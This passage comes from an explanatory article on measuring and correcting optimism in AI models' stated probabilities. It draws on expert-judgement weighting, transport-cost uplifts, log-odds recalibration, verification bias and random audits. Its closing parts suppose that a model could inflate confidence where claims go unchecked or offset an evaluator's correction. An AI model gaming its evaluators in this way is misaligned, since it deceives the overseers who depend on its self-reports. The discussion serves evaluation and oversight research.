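Engineer B is optimistic, since eight of the ten bridges cost more than B's middle estimate. The calibration score doesn't show the direction of the error, so an engineer with the opposite pattern, who had guessed far too high, would also score 0.006. The analyst doesn't raise B's estimates to correct for the optimism either. Colson and Cooke prefer the term "statistical accuracy" because "calibration" leads engineers to assume that somebody adjusts the experts' answers, as they would adjust an instrument.

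This limits what the classical model can do for a single AI model. The weights have to add up to 1, so an evaluator with only one expert can only accept or ignore its answer. With several AI models, the evaluator could favour the better ones, but each model's answers would stay as optimistic as before.

Which expert looks best also depends on whether the analyst plans to weight experts or correct their forecasts. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) imagines two people who forecast rain on 1,000 days, each giving 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% on 100 days apiece. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains on the days given less than 50% and always rains on the others. The second has the better Brier score, 0.083 against 0.168. Cooke uses this to argue against weighting experts by such scores, because anyone who took the second forecaster's percentages literally would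 be badly misled. The classical model would discard the second forecaster, but correction would help that forecaster most, because anyone who had seen the record could make the forecasts perfect by reading everything below 50% as "no" and everything above it as "yes".

### Seed questions in practice

In a study of the North American Great Lakes, researchers used the method to estimate how much damage invasive species had done after ships brought them in through the St Lawrence Seaway. They had to ask what fishing and water supply would have been worth if the seaway had never opened, which nobody can observe. Nine experts answered 41 such questions, along with 13 seed questions about matters like the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006. Official reports later supplied the answers to the seed questions.

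All nine were specialists, but their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. An equally weighted average of the panel scored 0.044. The performance-weighted combination used only two of the experts and scored 0.928. Both methods gave similar middle estimates, but the equally weighted average's 90% ranges were 34% wider. The researchers used the two experts' answers to estimate the damage at about $138 million a year.

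Such poor scores are common. Colson and Cooke found that, of about 320 experts in 33 studies, only 87 scored above 0.05 and about a third scored below 0.0001. In a fifth of the panels, no expert scored above 0.05. Reputation couldn't replace testing, because experts' ratings of one another reflected experience and publications but didn't predict scores.

The choice of seed questions also matters. Cooke's original 1988 work found that experts did no better than other people on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and that their scores on these didn't predict their performance in their own field. An evaluator who measures an AI model's bias on trivia and applies it to the model's claims about its own plans is making the same kind of inference that failed for these experts.

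### The dispute over cross-validation

The Great Lakes comparison is biased toward performance weights, because the researchers used the same 13 questions to choose the two experts and to score them. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested whether the advantage would hold on new questions by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights from the others and scoring the weighted combination on the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

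Cooke replied that this procedure is unfair to performance weights. Removing a question always moves weight towards the experts who got it wrong. Cooke later illustrated the point with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives each side 50%. If the analyst holds back one tail as the test, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined forecast gives tails only 32%.

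In 13 larger studies, Cooke instead split the seed questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. The probability of 20 or more such results by chance is only 0.5%. Cooke gives 0.12%, which is the probability of 21 or more.

In 2014, Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies. Performance weights did better in 45 of them. Some of the 62 were parts of a larger study with the same experts, so the results weren't fully independent.

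The most informative test is in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), which calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the ratio of their score (calibration times information) to that of equal weights fell from 3.4 on the questions used to set the weights to 1.4 on new questions. For the Great Lakes panel, the ratio fell from about 14 to 1.02, though with so few questions left for testing, a large difference in calibration could hardly have shown up.

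The remaining advantage also came entirely from narrower ranges. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones, but their calibration scores were about three-quarters as high. Someone who needs a precise estimate might accept that trade-off, but someone mainly worried about overconfidence might prefer the equal-weight average.

Cooke has also tested whether the differences between experts are due to luck. If they were, shuffling the answers at random among a panel's members would make no difference. In 58 studies, the real panels' average calibration fell on average at the 76th percentile of the shuffled ones, whereas luck alone would put it at the 50th. So some experts are reliably better than others, though judging by Cooke's figures, the experts in a fifth to a quarter of the panels might be interchangeable.

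The tests above don't show whether performance on seed questions predicts performance on the real ones, because they only use performance on some seed questions to predict performance on others. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that a true test is rarely possible, since analysts consult experts when they can't observe the answer. The two kinds of question can also differ within the same field. The weight of fish landed last year is on record, but the value a lake would have had without a seaway depends on a theory of what would have happened, so skill at the first kind of question may not carry over to the second.

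### Correction from past errors

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested in 1979 that forecasters should start from how similar cases turned out, an approach now known as the outside view. Kahneman often illustrated it with the story of a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on decision-making. The team members estimated that they would need one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked a curriculum specialist on the team how long comparable teams had taken. The specialist said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. The specialist had known this record but had still given an optimistic estimate. Similarly, the language models in Blandfort and Pawar's study gave more realistic answers about AI agents in general than about themselves.

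Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this advice into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The analyst collects finished projects of one type and ranks them by the percentage each went over budget. A planner who accepts an even chance of going over budget adds the median overrun to the new project's estimate as an uplift. A planner who will accept only a one-in-five chance uses the overrun that 80% of past projects stayed within. Flyvbjerg (2004) supplied these figures to the British government in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*.

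| Type of project | Uplift for an even chance of overrun | Uplift for a one-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

A railway that its promoters price at £100 million should therefore have a budget of £140 million, or £157 million for a cautious government. Unlike Cooke's weights, the uplift changes the estimate, and in a known direction. But a correction might transfer poorly even between neighbouring fields. A planner who had studied only roads would have budgeted £115 million for the same railway.

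The UK Treasury has its own uplifts for public projects, taken from a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. The Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives a range for each type of project. Appraisers start from the upper figure and reduce it as they show that they have dealt with the usual causes of overruns.

| Type of project | Addition to capital cost | Addition to building time |
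|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51% | 2–39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3–44% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% |

For IT systems, Flyvbjerg quotes a range of 10% to 200% from the same study. With a range that wide, the appraiser's judgement determines most of the correction, and the appraiser might be optimistic too.

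Some evidence suggests that corrected estimates come out roughly right. In research reported by the UK's Department for Transport, rail estimates that already included uplifts and contingency funds rose by an average of only 7% as projects moved from stage to stage. The estimates were still too optimistic, but the error was far smaller than the 40% that Flyvbjerg found for uncorrected rail budgets. The average doesn't show how far off individual projects were, and the contingency funds account for part of the improvement.

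An uplift corrects low cost estimates even when no one knows why they were low. Flyvbjerg has argued that promoters sometimes understate costs deliberately to win approval, and an uplift corrects for this as well as for honest optimism. But promoters who know that the government will add 40% can lower their first estimate to compensate. A language model whose training rewarded a high corrected score might similarly learn to raise its uncorrected score to offset the correction.

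The correction worked for railways because planners had a record of finished railways, so they could correct one kind of claim using outcomes for the same kind. An evaluator can do this for a model's claims about patches, but there is no such record for the model's claim that its plan for a safe successor will work.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The closest human parallel to that last case is a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, some specialists and the rest superforecasters, for probabilities of disasters by 2100 and for many short-run forecasts. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the typical specialist gave human extinction a 6% chance and the typical superforecaster 1%. For any catastrophe, including extinction, the figures were 20% and 9%. Participants argued for four months, with prizes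 for persuasion, but few changed their minds.

Nobody can score the forecasters' long-run risk estimates now, so the Forecasting Research Institute hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose estimates to believe. By 2025 it had answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that forecasters' accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with their long-run estimates of any risk.

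This is weak evidence that no link exists, because 38 questions measure skill badly. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) found in simulations that even 100 questions don't reliably separate better forecasters from worse ones, because chance in which events happen dominates the scores. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) concludes that skill accounts for only a tiny proportion of the variation in Brier scores in its example tournament. If skill accounted for a tenth of the variation in the 169 participants' scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and worry would appear as about 0.13, which is too small to be statistically significant in a group that size.

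The same forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy and too cautious about AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Adjusting their AI forecasts to correct for the optimism they showed about hydrogen would have made those forecasts worse.

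Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most concerned about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The researchers think people may look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect a result that could embarrass them. If so, this would violate premise 4, the assumption that a forecaster doesn't answer differently when someone can check, and the short-run questions would have revealed little about the lean in the long-run answers. But a person could also honestly expect a few quiet years followed by great danger, and these data can't show which explanation is right.

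The format of the question may matter even more for very small probabilities. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. A bias measured on answers in percentages might not apply to answers in odds.

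### Overconfidence and optimism as human traits

Experiments that Joshua Klayman and colleagues published in 1999 suggest that overconfidence is partly a stable trait, but not stable enough for one measurement to correct a person's claims on every subject. Some people were consistently more overconfident than others, but the bias also varied with the subject of the questions and varied greatly with their form. People showed little overconfidence when they chose between two answers and a great deal when they gave ranges, as Cooke's experts do.

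Correlations in overconfidence between tasks are hard to interpret because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy. Suppose each person's stated confidence is the same on two tests. If accuracy varies between people as much as confidence does, but is unrelated to confidence and uncorrelated between the tests, overconfidence on the two tests will correlate at only 0.5. Now suppose everyone states 80% confidence on every question, and accuracy on the two tests correlates at 0.6 because some people know more than others. Overconfidence will also correlate at 0.6, although nobody is more confident than anyone else. A psychologist who saw only that correlation might conclude that some people have an overconfident character, when in fact they just know less. The same problem arises in comparing AI models, because weak models get more questions wrong across tasks.

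In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This seems to reflect general pessimism or optimism about the world. Because nobody knows the true risks, this consistency across topics doesn't show who is biased.

Optimism about oneself seems to be partly separate from optimism about the world. Opinion surveys often find that people expect their own lives to go better than their country. These averages don't show whether the people who are most hopeful about themselves are also the most hopeful about everyone else. Many studies of personal optimism don't show this either, because they rely on the misleading comparison with the average person that Harris and colleagues examined. Finding out would require the same people's probabilities for events in their own lives and in the world, and the outcomes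 of both. The human evidence is therefore no good reason to assume that a model's bias about elections matches its bias about its own conduct.

### Where AI models differ from experts

An evaluator can ask a model thousands of seed questions, far more than Cooke can ask human experts. Experts are busy, so a typical panel answers about ten, which Cooke says is enough to detect only gross differences. With errors as variable as those of the patch reviewer in "Separating bias from other forecast errors", 2,000 independent questions would be enough to estimate the signed bias to within about 2 points.

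An evaluator can also rerun a model with no memory of its first attempt, whereas a person who has just estimated the chance that a bridge will stay within budget will subtract that number from 100% to get the chance that it won't.

AI models provide fewer independent experts, however, because a few companies make the leading models and train them on much of the same text. Cooke's method works by finding the one or two members of a panel who judge their own uncertainty well, so it fails if the panel has no such members. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, three models from different companies made the same prediction about most tasks before starting work, and most of those shared predictions were wrong, so reweighting the models would have changed little.

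The record of any one model is also short. Transport planners could use decades of finished railways because people kept underestimating railways in much the same way. Even so, the Department for Transport has commissioned new research on its uplifts, and *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) reviewed that research. A developer may replace a model within months, and the new version could have a different bias. Cho and Koshiyama found that post-training raised the yes-bias of some models and lowered that of others. An evaluator can easily repeat the thousands of quick questions on each new version. But if a claim takes three years to check, its outcome will reveal the bias of a model that nobody uses any more. That outcome will help with the current model only if the bias has carried over between versions, which an evaluator can test only on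 the quick questions.

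## Correcting a claim that cannot be checked

Flyvbjerg could add 40% to any railway budget because costs have no upper limit, but a probability can't exceed 100%. The claims that most need correcting are often close to that limit, such as a 99.9% chance that an action is safe. An evaluator therefore needs a scale on which a corrected probability can't exceed 100%. The evaluator also needs a range of error, because nobody has measured the model's bias in the domain of the target claim.

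### Recalibration in log-odds

On the log-odds scale, which Cox's calibration regression also uses, an evaluator can add or subtract any amount and still get a probability between 0% and 100% after converting back. A 95% chance, or odds of 19 to 1, has log-odds of ln 19 = 2.94.

Platt scaling uses the line from Cox's regression to correct stated probabilities:

corrected log-odds = α + β × stated log-odds

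For the patch reviewer that gave 90% and 60% when the right figures were 70% and 40%, the intercept α was −0.69 and the slope β was 0.70. That line would convert a stated 95% to about 80%.

Estimating a slope requires stated probabilities that are well spread out. When they cluster, the evaluator can fix β at 1 and estimate only the intercept. Statisticians who test medical prediction models call this calibration-in-the-large, as Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017) explain in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*. The bias is then a single number, *b*, the amount by which the stated log-odds are too high. A bias of 0.8 means the model overstates the odds of good outcomes by a factor of e^0.8, or about 2.2.

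The choice of scale can matter a lot. One test estimated Qwen3-8B's bias on each of ten question sets from its bias on the other nine, then used that estimate to correct the model's stated confidence. When the correction was in percentage points, the predicted success rate was off by 17 points on average, hardly better than the 20-point error from ignoring the model's confidence. When the correction was in log-odds, the average error was only 9 points, so the model's confidence was much more informative than the percentage-point correction suggested. The largest log-odds error was still 28 points, on a mathematics competition where the correction predicted 47% and the model scored 19%.

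### From measured domains to a new one

Suppose an evaluator measures another model's bias in six domains, with so many questions in each that sampling error is negligible. The biases, in log-odds, are 0.0 in forecasting, 0.4 in trivia, 0.7 in chemistry, 0.8 in mathematics, 1.2 on short programs and 1.7 on long software tasks. Their mean is 0.8 and their standard deviation is 0.6.

A hierarchical model describes such data on two levels, with questions inside domains and domains inside a wider population. Write the bias in domain *d* as

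*b_d* = μ + δ*_d*,

where μ is the model's mean bias over all domains and δ*_d* is the domain's own deviation, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. The evaluator estimates μ as 0.8 and τ as 0.6.

Now the model claims a 95% chance that its plan will work in a seventh domain, where nobody has outcome data. The best guess for its bias there is 0.8 in log-odds. A 95% chance is 2.94 in log-odds, and subtracting 0.8 leaves 2.14, or about 89.5%.

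This guess could be wrong because the bias in the new domain may deviate from the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and because six domains give a rough estimate of that mean, with a standard error of 0.6/√6 = 0.24. The combined standard deviation is √(0.6² + 0.24²) = 0.65. On a normal distribution, the 95% range for the bias is 0.8 ± 1.96 × 0.65, or −0.47 to 2.07, which puts the corrected probability between 71% and 97%.

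That calculation treats τ as known, but the evaluator estimated it from only six numbers. Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate by replacing 1.96 with 2.57, which widens the range to between 62% and 98%.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the spread between domains, so asking more questions in each of the six domains would not narrow the range. Even measuring a thousand domains would narrow it only to between 72% and 97%.

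The evaluator could also mistake certainty about the model's average bias for certainty about its bias in a new domain. The 95% confidence interval for the mean bias runs from 0.17 to 1.43, so the model is clearly optimistic on average. But the 95% range for its bias in a new domain runs from −0.87 to 2.47, and there is about a one in seven chance that it isn't optimistic in that domain.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine trials of a drug. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, reanalysed seven trials of an antidepressant. On average, the drug improved depression scores by 3.6 points more than a placebo did, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 5.0. The predicted range for a new group of patients was much wider. With one method, it ran from 8.1 points better than placebo to 0.9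 points worse.

Even these wider ranges are less dependable than their label suggests. In simulations that resembled the seven trials, Mátrai and colleagues found that most methods produced "95%" ranges that covered only about 80–90% of new results on average. Any single range could cover nearly all of them or far fewer. Researchers also disagree on the formula. With six domains, the usual formula would use four degrees of freedom instead of five, an adjustment that *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes as ad hoc. This adjustment would lower the bottom of the model's range from 62% to 59%.

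### A stated risk of 0.1%

Suppose the same model gives a 0.1% chance that its planned action will cause damage. Optimism makes this figure too low because damage is a bad outcome, so the evaluator adds 0.8 to the log-odds instead of subtracting it. The corrected risk is about 0.22%.

| Claim | Stated | Corrected | 95% range (normal) | 95% range (*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan will work | 95% | 89.5% | 71% to 97% | 62% to 98% |
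| The action will cause damage | 0.1% | 0.22% | 0.06% to 0.79% | 0.04% to 1.2% |

If an evaluator measured the bias as 20 percentage points and subtracted it from the stated 99.9% chance of no damage, the result would be 79.9%. The estimated risk of damage would rise from 0.1% to 20.1%, about 200 times as high. The same subtraction would imply that even printing today's date has about a one-in-five chance of causing damage.

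That result is absurd, but it doesn't prove that log-odds are the right scale. The table shows three corrections to the same stated chances of success, each sized so that 70% becomes 50%. The last uses positions on the normal curve, as Satopää and colleagues do in their model of bias and noise.

| Stated chance of success | Minus 20 points | Minus 0.85 in log-odds | Minus 0.52 on the normal curve |
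|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 39.1% | 39.3% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 79.9% | 99.77% | 99.49% |

The three corrections are almost identical between 50% and 70%. An evaluator would need about 25,000 questions with a stated probability of 60% to tell 39.1% from 40%. But in the last row, the implied failure risk is 20.1%, 0.23% or 0.51%, depending on the scale. An evaluator could tell which is right only from the outcomes of claims near 99.9%, and would need about 3,000 of them to separate 0.23% from 0.51%.

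The slope causes a similar problem. The line with α = −0.69 and β = 0.70 would correct a stated 99.9% to 98.4%, raising the estimated failure risk from 0.1% to 1.6%. A model that exaggerates slightly on ordinary questions might therefore understate rare risks by a large factor, and an evaluator who had fixed the slope at 1 would miss this.

### What the range assumes

The ranges in the table assume the 0.8 is all optimism. Suppose the evaluator measured it only on questions about success, and that 0.5 of it is yes-bias and 0.3 is optimism. When this model is asked whether an action will cause damage, it overstates the log-odds by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The correction should lower the stated risk from 0.1% to 0.08%, but the evaluator has more than doubled it.

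The ranges also assume that biases follow a normal distribution across domains. Snell and colleagues found in simulations of medical models that this assumption was usually reasonable for the intercept, but that the distribution became lopsided when the factors behind an outcome had very different effects in different places. A few domains with an extreme bias would make the true range wider on one side.

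The weakest assumption is that the new domain is a random draw from the same population as the other six. The evaluator chose those six because someone could check the answers, and checkable questions may be easier, shorter or closer to the model's training tasks. The model might also answer differently when it expects a check, which the next section discusses.

### Reweighting the checkable questions

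An evaluator can measure and adjust for some differences between checkable and uncheckable claims. Suppose 80% of the checkable claims concern short tasks, on which the model's bias is +5 percentage points, and 20% concern long tasks, on which it is +30. The average bias is +10. The proportions are reversed among the uncheckable claims, so the evaluator counts each checkable claim about a short task a quarter as much and each one about a long task four times as much, which gives a reweighted bias of +25.

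This method is valid under covariate shift, which means that the mix of cases differs between the two groups, but cases with the same recorded features have the same chance of each outcome in both. Reweighting also reduces precision, so a hundred claims weighted this way give an estimate about as precise as 31 unweighted ones would, because the result depends heavily on the 20 long tasks.

An evaluator would have to calculate new weights for every new collection of uncheckable claims. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, show how to avoid this with a single predictor. Their method relies on multicalibration, a property that computer scientists developed to prevent algorithms from making systematic errors about particular groups of people. Let *p̃*(*X*) be the corrected probability for a claim with features *X*, such as its length, subject and stated confidence, and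 let *Y* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it isn't. The predictor is multicalibrated if

|E[*c*(*X*)(*Y* − *p̃*(*X*))]| ≤ α

for every weighting function *c* in a large collection, where α is now a small tolerance. In other words, the predictor's average error stays near zero under every weighting in the collection. An algorithm achieves this by repeatedly searching for a weighting under which the predictions are biased and then correcting them.

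The guarantee for new populations follows in one step. Write *w*(*X*) for the weights that would make the checkable claims resemble the uncheckable ones. Under covariate shift,

average error on uncheckable claims = E[*w*(*X*)(*Y* − *p̃*(*X*))], taken over the checkable claims.

If *w* is in the collection, the right-hand side is at most α, even though nobody knew *w* when building the predictor. If *w* is only close to a member of the collection, the error can grow by a matching amount.

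Kim and colleagues tested this on two US health surveys. Within 15 years, 27.7% of the adults in the first survey had died, compared with 17.6% in the second, so the first survey's death rate overestimated the second's by 10.1 percentage points. Reweighting reduced the error to 2.4 points, and a multicalibrated predictor trained only on the first survey reduced it to 0.5. In another experiment, on voting, they exaggerated the differences between two groups. One multicalibrated predictor stayed accurate, but another made considerable errors because its collection of weightings didn't fit the way the groups differed.

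Later work has extended the result, though still for covariate shift. *HappyMap* (2023) applies it to ranges of uncertainty as well as averages, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which the predictor remains multicalibrated in the new population.

### When checkability is related to error

Reweighting and multicalibration both fail if uncheckable claims are true less often than checkable claims that look the same. Suppose a model states 90% confidence that it succeeded at each of many long software tasks. Some tasks had automatic tests, which also corrected the model's confidence during training, and it succeeded at 80% of those. The rest had no tests, and it succeeded at only 55% of them. Only the long tasks with tests have known outcomes, so both methods will estimate 80% for the untested tasks too.

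Recording whether a task has tests doesn't solve this, because the evaluator would then need to give more weight to long tasks without tests, and the checkable claims include none.

Evidence from social science suggests that this kind of failure is common even where nobody expects it. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) used 680 studies in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same experiments. They predicted the result at one site from the result at another, after adjusting for participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education and political views. Their 95% ranges contained the true result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes did worse than ranges with no adjustment.

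Jin and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they measured both kinds of difference in comparable units, the hidden difference between sites was usually no larger than the visible one, so they used the visible difference to set the width of the range. An evaluator could similarly widen the range for claims that look very unlike the checkable ones. But the researchers limit their result to differences that arise from many small chance events, and the way developers train models may link checkability to error.

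### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors have dealt with a similar problem for decades in diagnosing prostate cancer. A blood test measures a protein called PSA, but only a biopsy can confirm the disease. According to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, doctors typically recommend a biopsy only when PSA is above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. They therefore know little about cancer in men below that threshold.

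Suppose 1,000 men take such a test, with these results.

| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 800 |
| Men who have a biopsy | 180 | 80 |
| Cancers found | 90 | 8 |

The biopsies found 98 cancers, and the test had detected 90 of them. A researcher who looked only at these men would conclude that the test detects 92% of cancers. But the 80 men biopsied after a negative test represent 800 men, so there are probably about 80 cancers in that group, compared with about 100 among the men who tested positive. The test therefore detects only about 100 of 180 cancers, or 56%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* confirms that leaving out unverified patients generally makes a test seem better at finding disease than it is, and worse at recognizing healthy people.

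Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983. It assumes that men with the same test result are equally likely to have cancer whether or not they had a biopsy. That assumption fails if doctors chose the 80 men because they had other symptoms. If only 2% of the remaining 720 have cancer, the test detects about 82% of cancers, but no one could tell that from the biopsy results.

The correction is also sensitive to chance when the verified patients include few missed cases. Each of the eight cancers in the second column stands for ten men. If there had been four instead, the estimate would rise from 56% to 71%. The same study on PSA testing found the available corrections inadequate in this situation.

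An AI model's risk estimate can act like the blood test. Evaluators will probably investigate the actions that a model rates as risky and let through most of those it rates as safe. The dangerous actions it rated as safe, like the missed cancers, are rare, and they are the errors that an optimistic model would make. Researchers may not notice this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

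### Bounds without transfer

An evaluator who trusts none of these assumptions can still calculate what the checked claims establish alone. The economist Charles Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts from the identity

share true = (share true among checked) × (share checked) + (share true among unchecked) × (share unchecked).

The only unknown is the share of unchecked claims that are true, which must be between 0% and 100%. If an evaluator checks 600 of 1,000 claims and 80% of those are true, then between 48% and 88% of all the claims are true. The gap between these bounds always equals the unchecked share, here 40%, however many claims there are. For a target claim that is itself unchecked, the bounds are 0% and 100%.

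Narrower bounds require an assumption about the unchecked claims, usually that they are true as often as checked claims with the same features. Manski points out that no data can refute this assumption, because it concerns only outcomes that nobody has seen. According to his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make conclusions less believable, and he recommends trying assumptions of intermediate strength.

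One such assumption is that the model is at least as optimistic on uncheckable claims as on checkable ones. This is plausible if training corrects a model mainly where outcomes are easy to observe. Under this assumption, if the measured bias is 0.8, a stated 95% should be corrected to at most 89.5%, and a stated 0.1% risk to at least 0.22%. These bounds can justify rejecting a plan but not approving one. A company that tolerates a risk of 0.2% would reject the plan, but one that tolerates 1% could not decide from the bound alone, since the true risk could be anything from 0.22% up.

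Even this assumption is stronger than it sounds, because in the six-domain example the bias was below 0.8 in three domains and zero in forecasting. If we assume only that the new domain's bias is at least as large as the smallest one measured, that minimum is zero and we make no correction.

Adding an upper limit on the bias makes approval possible. If the evaluator believes the bias on uncheckable claims is at most twice the measured 0.8, a stated 95% means between 79% and 89.5%. The evaluator could also calculate how large the bias would have to be to change the decision. If a company goes ahead with plans that have at least an 80% chance of working, a stated 95% supports going ahead unless the bias exceeds 1.56. Only long software tasks, at 1.7, had a bias that large. The decision then depends on whether the plan resembles a long software task, which people can discuss without agreeing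 on an exact correction.

### Auditing a random sample

When claims can be checked but checking all of them would take too much time or money, an auditor can check a random sample. The sampled claims differ from the rest only by chance, so the auditor doesn't need to assume that calibration on other questions carries over to these claims.

The model's own estimates can make such audits more precise. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the evaluator averages the estimates for all the claims and subtracts the average error on the audited ones. Suppose a model reviews 10,000 patches and gives them an average 73% chance of working. The evaluator fully tests 200 of them, picked at random. The model's estimates for those 200 average 74%, but only 36% work, so its average error is 38 points. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 73 − 38 = 35%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge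 Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average, however biased the model's judgements are.

The corrected estimate isn't necessarily more precise than the 36% from the audits alone. In a more general version, the evaluator first multiplies the model's estimates by a number λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the result is still unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as the audits alone. If there are many unaudited claims and ρ is the correlation between estimates and outcomes, the best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.7, the evaluator therefore needs about half as many audits for the same precision.

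A model's estimates save almost no audits if the model can barely tell good patches from bad ones. The GPT reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study had an AUROC of 0.58, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.13, so using their estimates would reduce the number of audits by about 2%.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, used a model's confidence in another way. They grouped answers by stated confidence, audited a random sample from each group, and weighted the results by group size to estimate the model's accuracy. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, because it is only used to group the answers. GPT-5.5 got 80.5% of about 8,000 academic questions right. With 200 audits divided in proportion to group size, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 points. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8, so grouping gave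 the same accuracy with roughly a fifth fewer audits. Giving every group the same number of audits raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in one or two groups.

They also examined whether a second model could replace some of the human checking. Let *s* be the share of right answers that this judge accepts, *f* the share of wrong answers it accepts, and *q* the share of all answers it accepts. Then

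share right = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

On questions with images, GPT-5.5 as a judge accepted 84% of right answers (*s*) and 40% of wrong ones (*f*). If it accepted 65% of a model's answers, about 56% of them would be right. But people have to check answers to measure *s* and *f*, and errors in those figures affect the estimate more when *s* − *f* is small. Choi and colleagues found that using the judge reduced human checking in only 6 of 56 pairs of models on the academic questions, and in none on the image questions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as much human checking as a plain audit. A judge that accepts nearly every answer will usually be right about a strong model, but its verdicts are little help in estimating how often that model is wrong.

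The claims that matter most, such as those about research projects that take months to check, are the hardest to audit. If the errors vary as much as they did for the 100 patches in the section on forecast errors, auditing 20 projects would measure the bias to within about 21 points either way. That is enough to detect a bias as large as the patch reviewers' 38 points, but not one of 10. A few outcomes from the right domain can still be useful. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, trained a small network to correct a model's confidence using the model's errors on a few labelled examples of the task. It reduced average calibration error by 41–73% on tasks and models that were not used in its training. The network needs those examples, so it can't help with a claim from a domain that has no outcomes at all.

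The evaluator has to choose at random which claims to audit, from a pool that includes the ones that seem safest. Auditing whichever claims are easiest to check would bring back verification bias.

### What correcting the average leaves unchanged

A correction that applies the same increasing function to every claimed probability keeps the claims in the same order, as rescaling did with the GPT patch reviews, so it can't change the AUROC. If a model gives one plan a 95% chance of being safe and another 90%, subtracting 0.8 in log-odds gives 89.5% and 80%. The evaluator will still choose the first plan, even if the second is safer.

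Using different corrections for different domains can change how answers rank by confidence. In the six-domain example, a stated 95% on a long software task becomes 78%, while a stated 90% on a trivia question becomes 86%, so the evaluator now correctly trusts the trivia answer more. This improvement depends on having recorded outcomes in each domain, and a target claim has none.

A corrected average is more useful for planning than for identifying which actions will cause harm. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and estimates a 0.1% risk of damage for each, the evaluator should expect about two incidents instead of one, and perhaps as many as eight on the normal range. A company could use that figure to decide how much to spend on backups or whether to use the agent. To find the harmful actions in advance, it would need information that isn't in the model's stated probabilities, such as a sandbox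 test or a review by someone who knows the system.

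## When the model can tell what will be checked

Most of the corrections in the previous section depend on premise 4, that the model answers the same way whether or not the evaluator can check. The way developers train AI models gives a reason to doubt this. Training rewards the model for being right when software can check the answer, but when it can't, a person or another AI grades the answer, partly by how good it looks. A model trained in both ways could learn to assess itself accurately on tasks that software can check and too favourably on the rest.

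### Apparent-success-seeking

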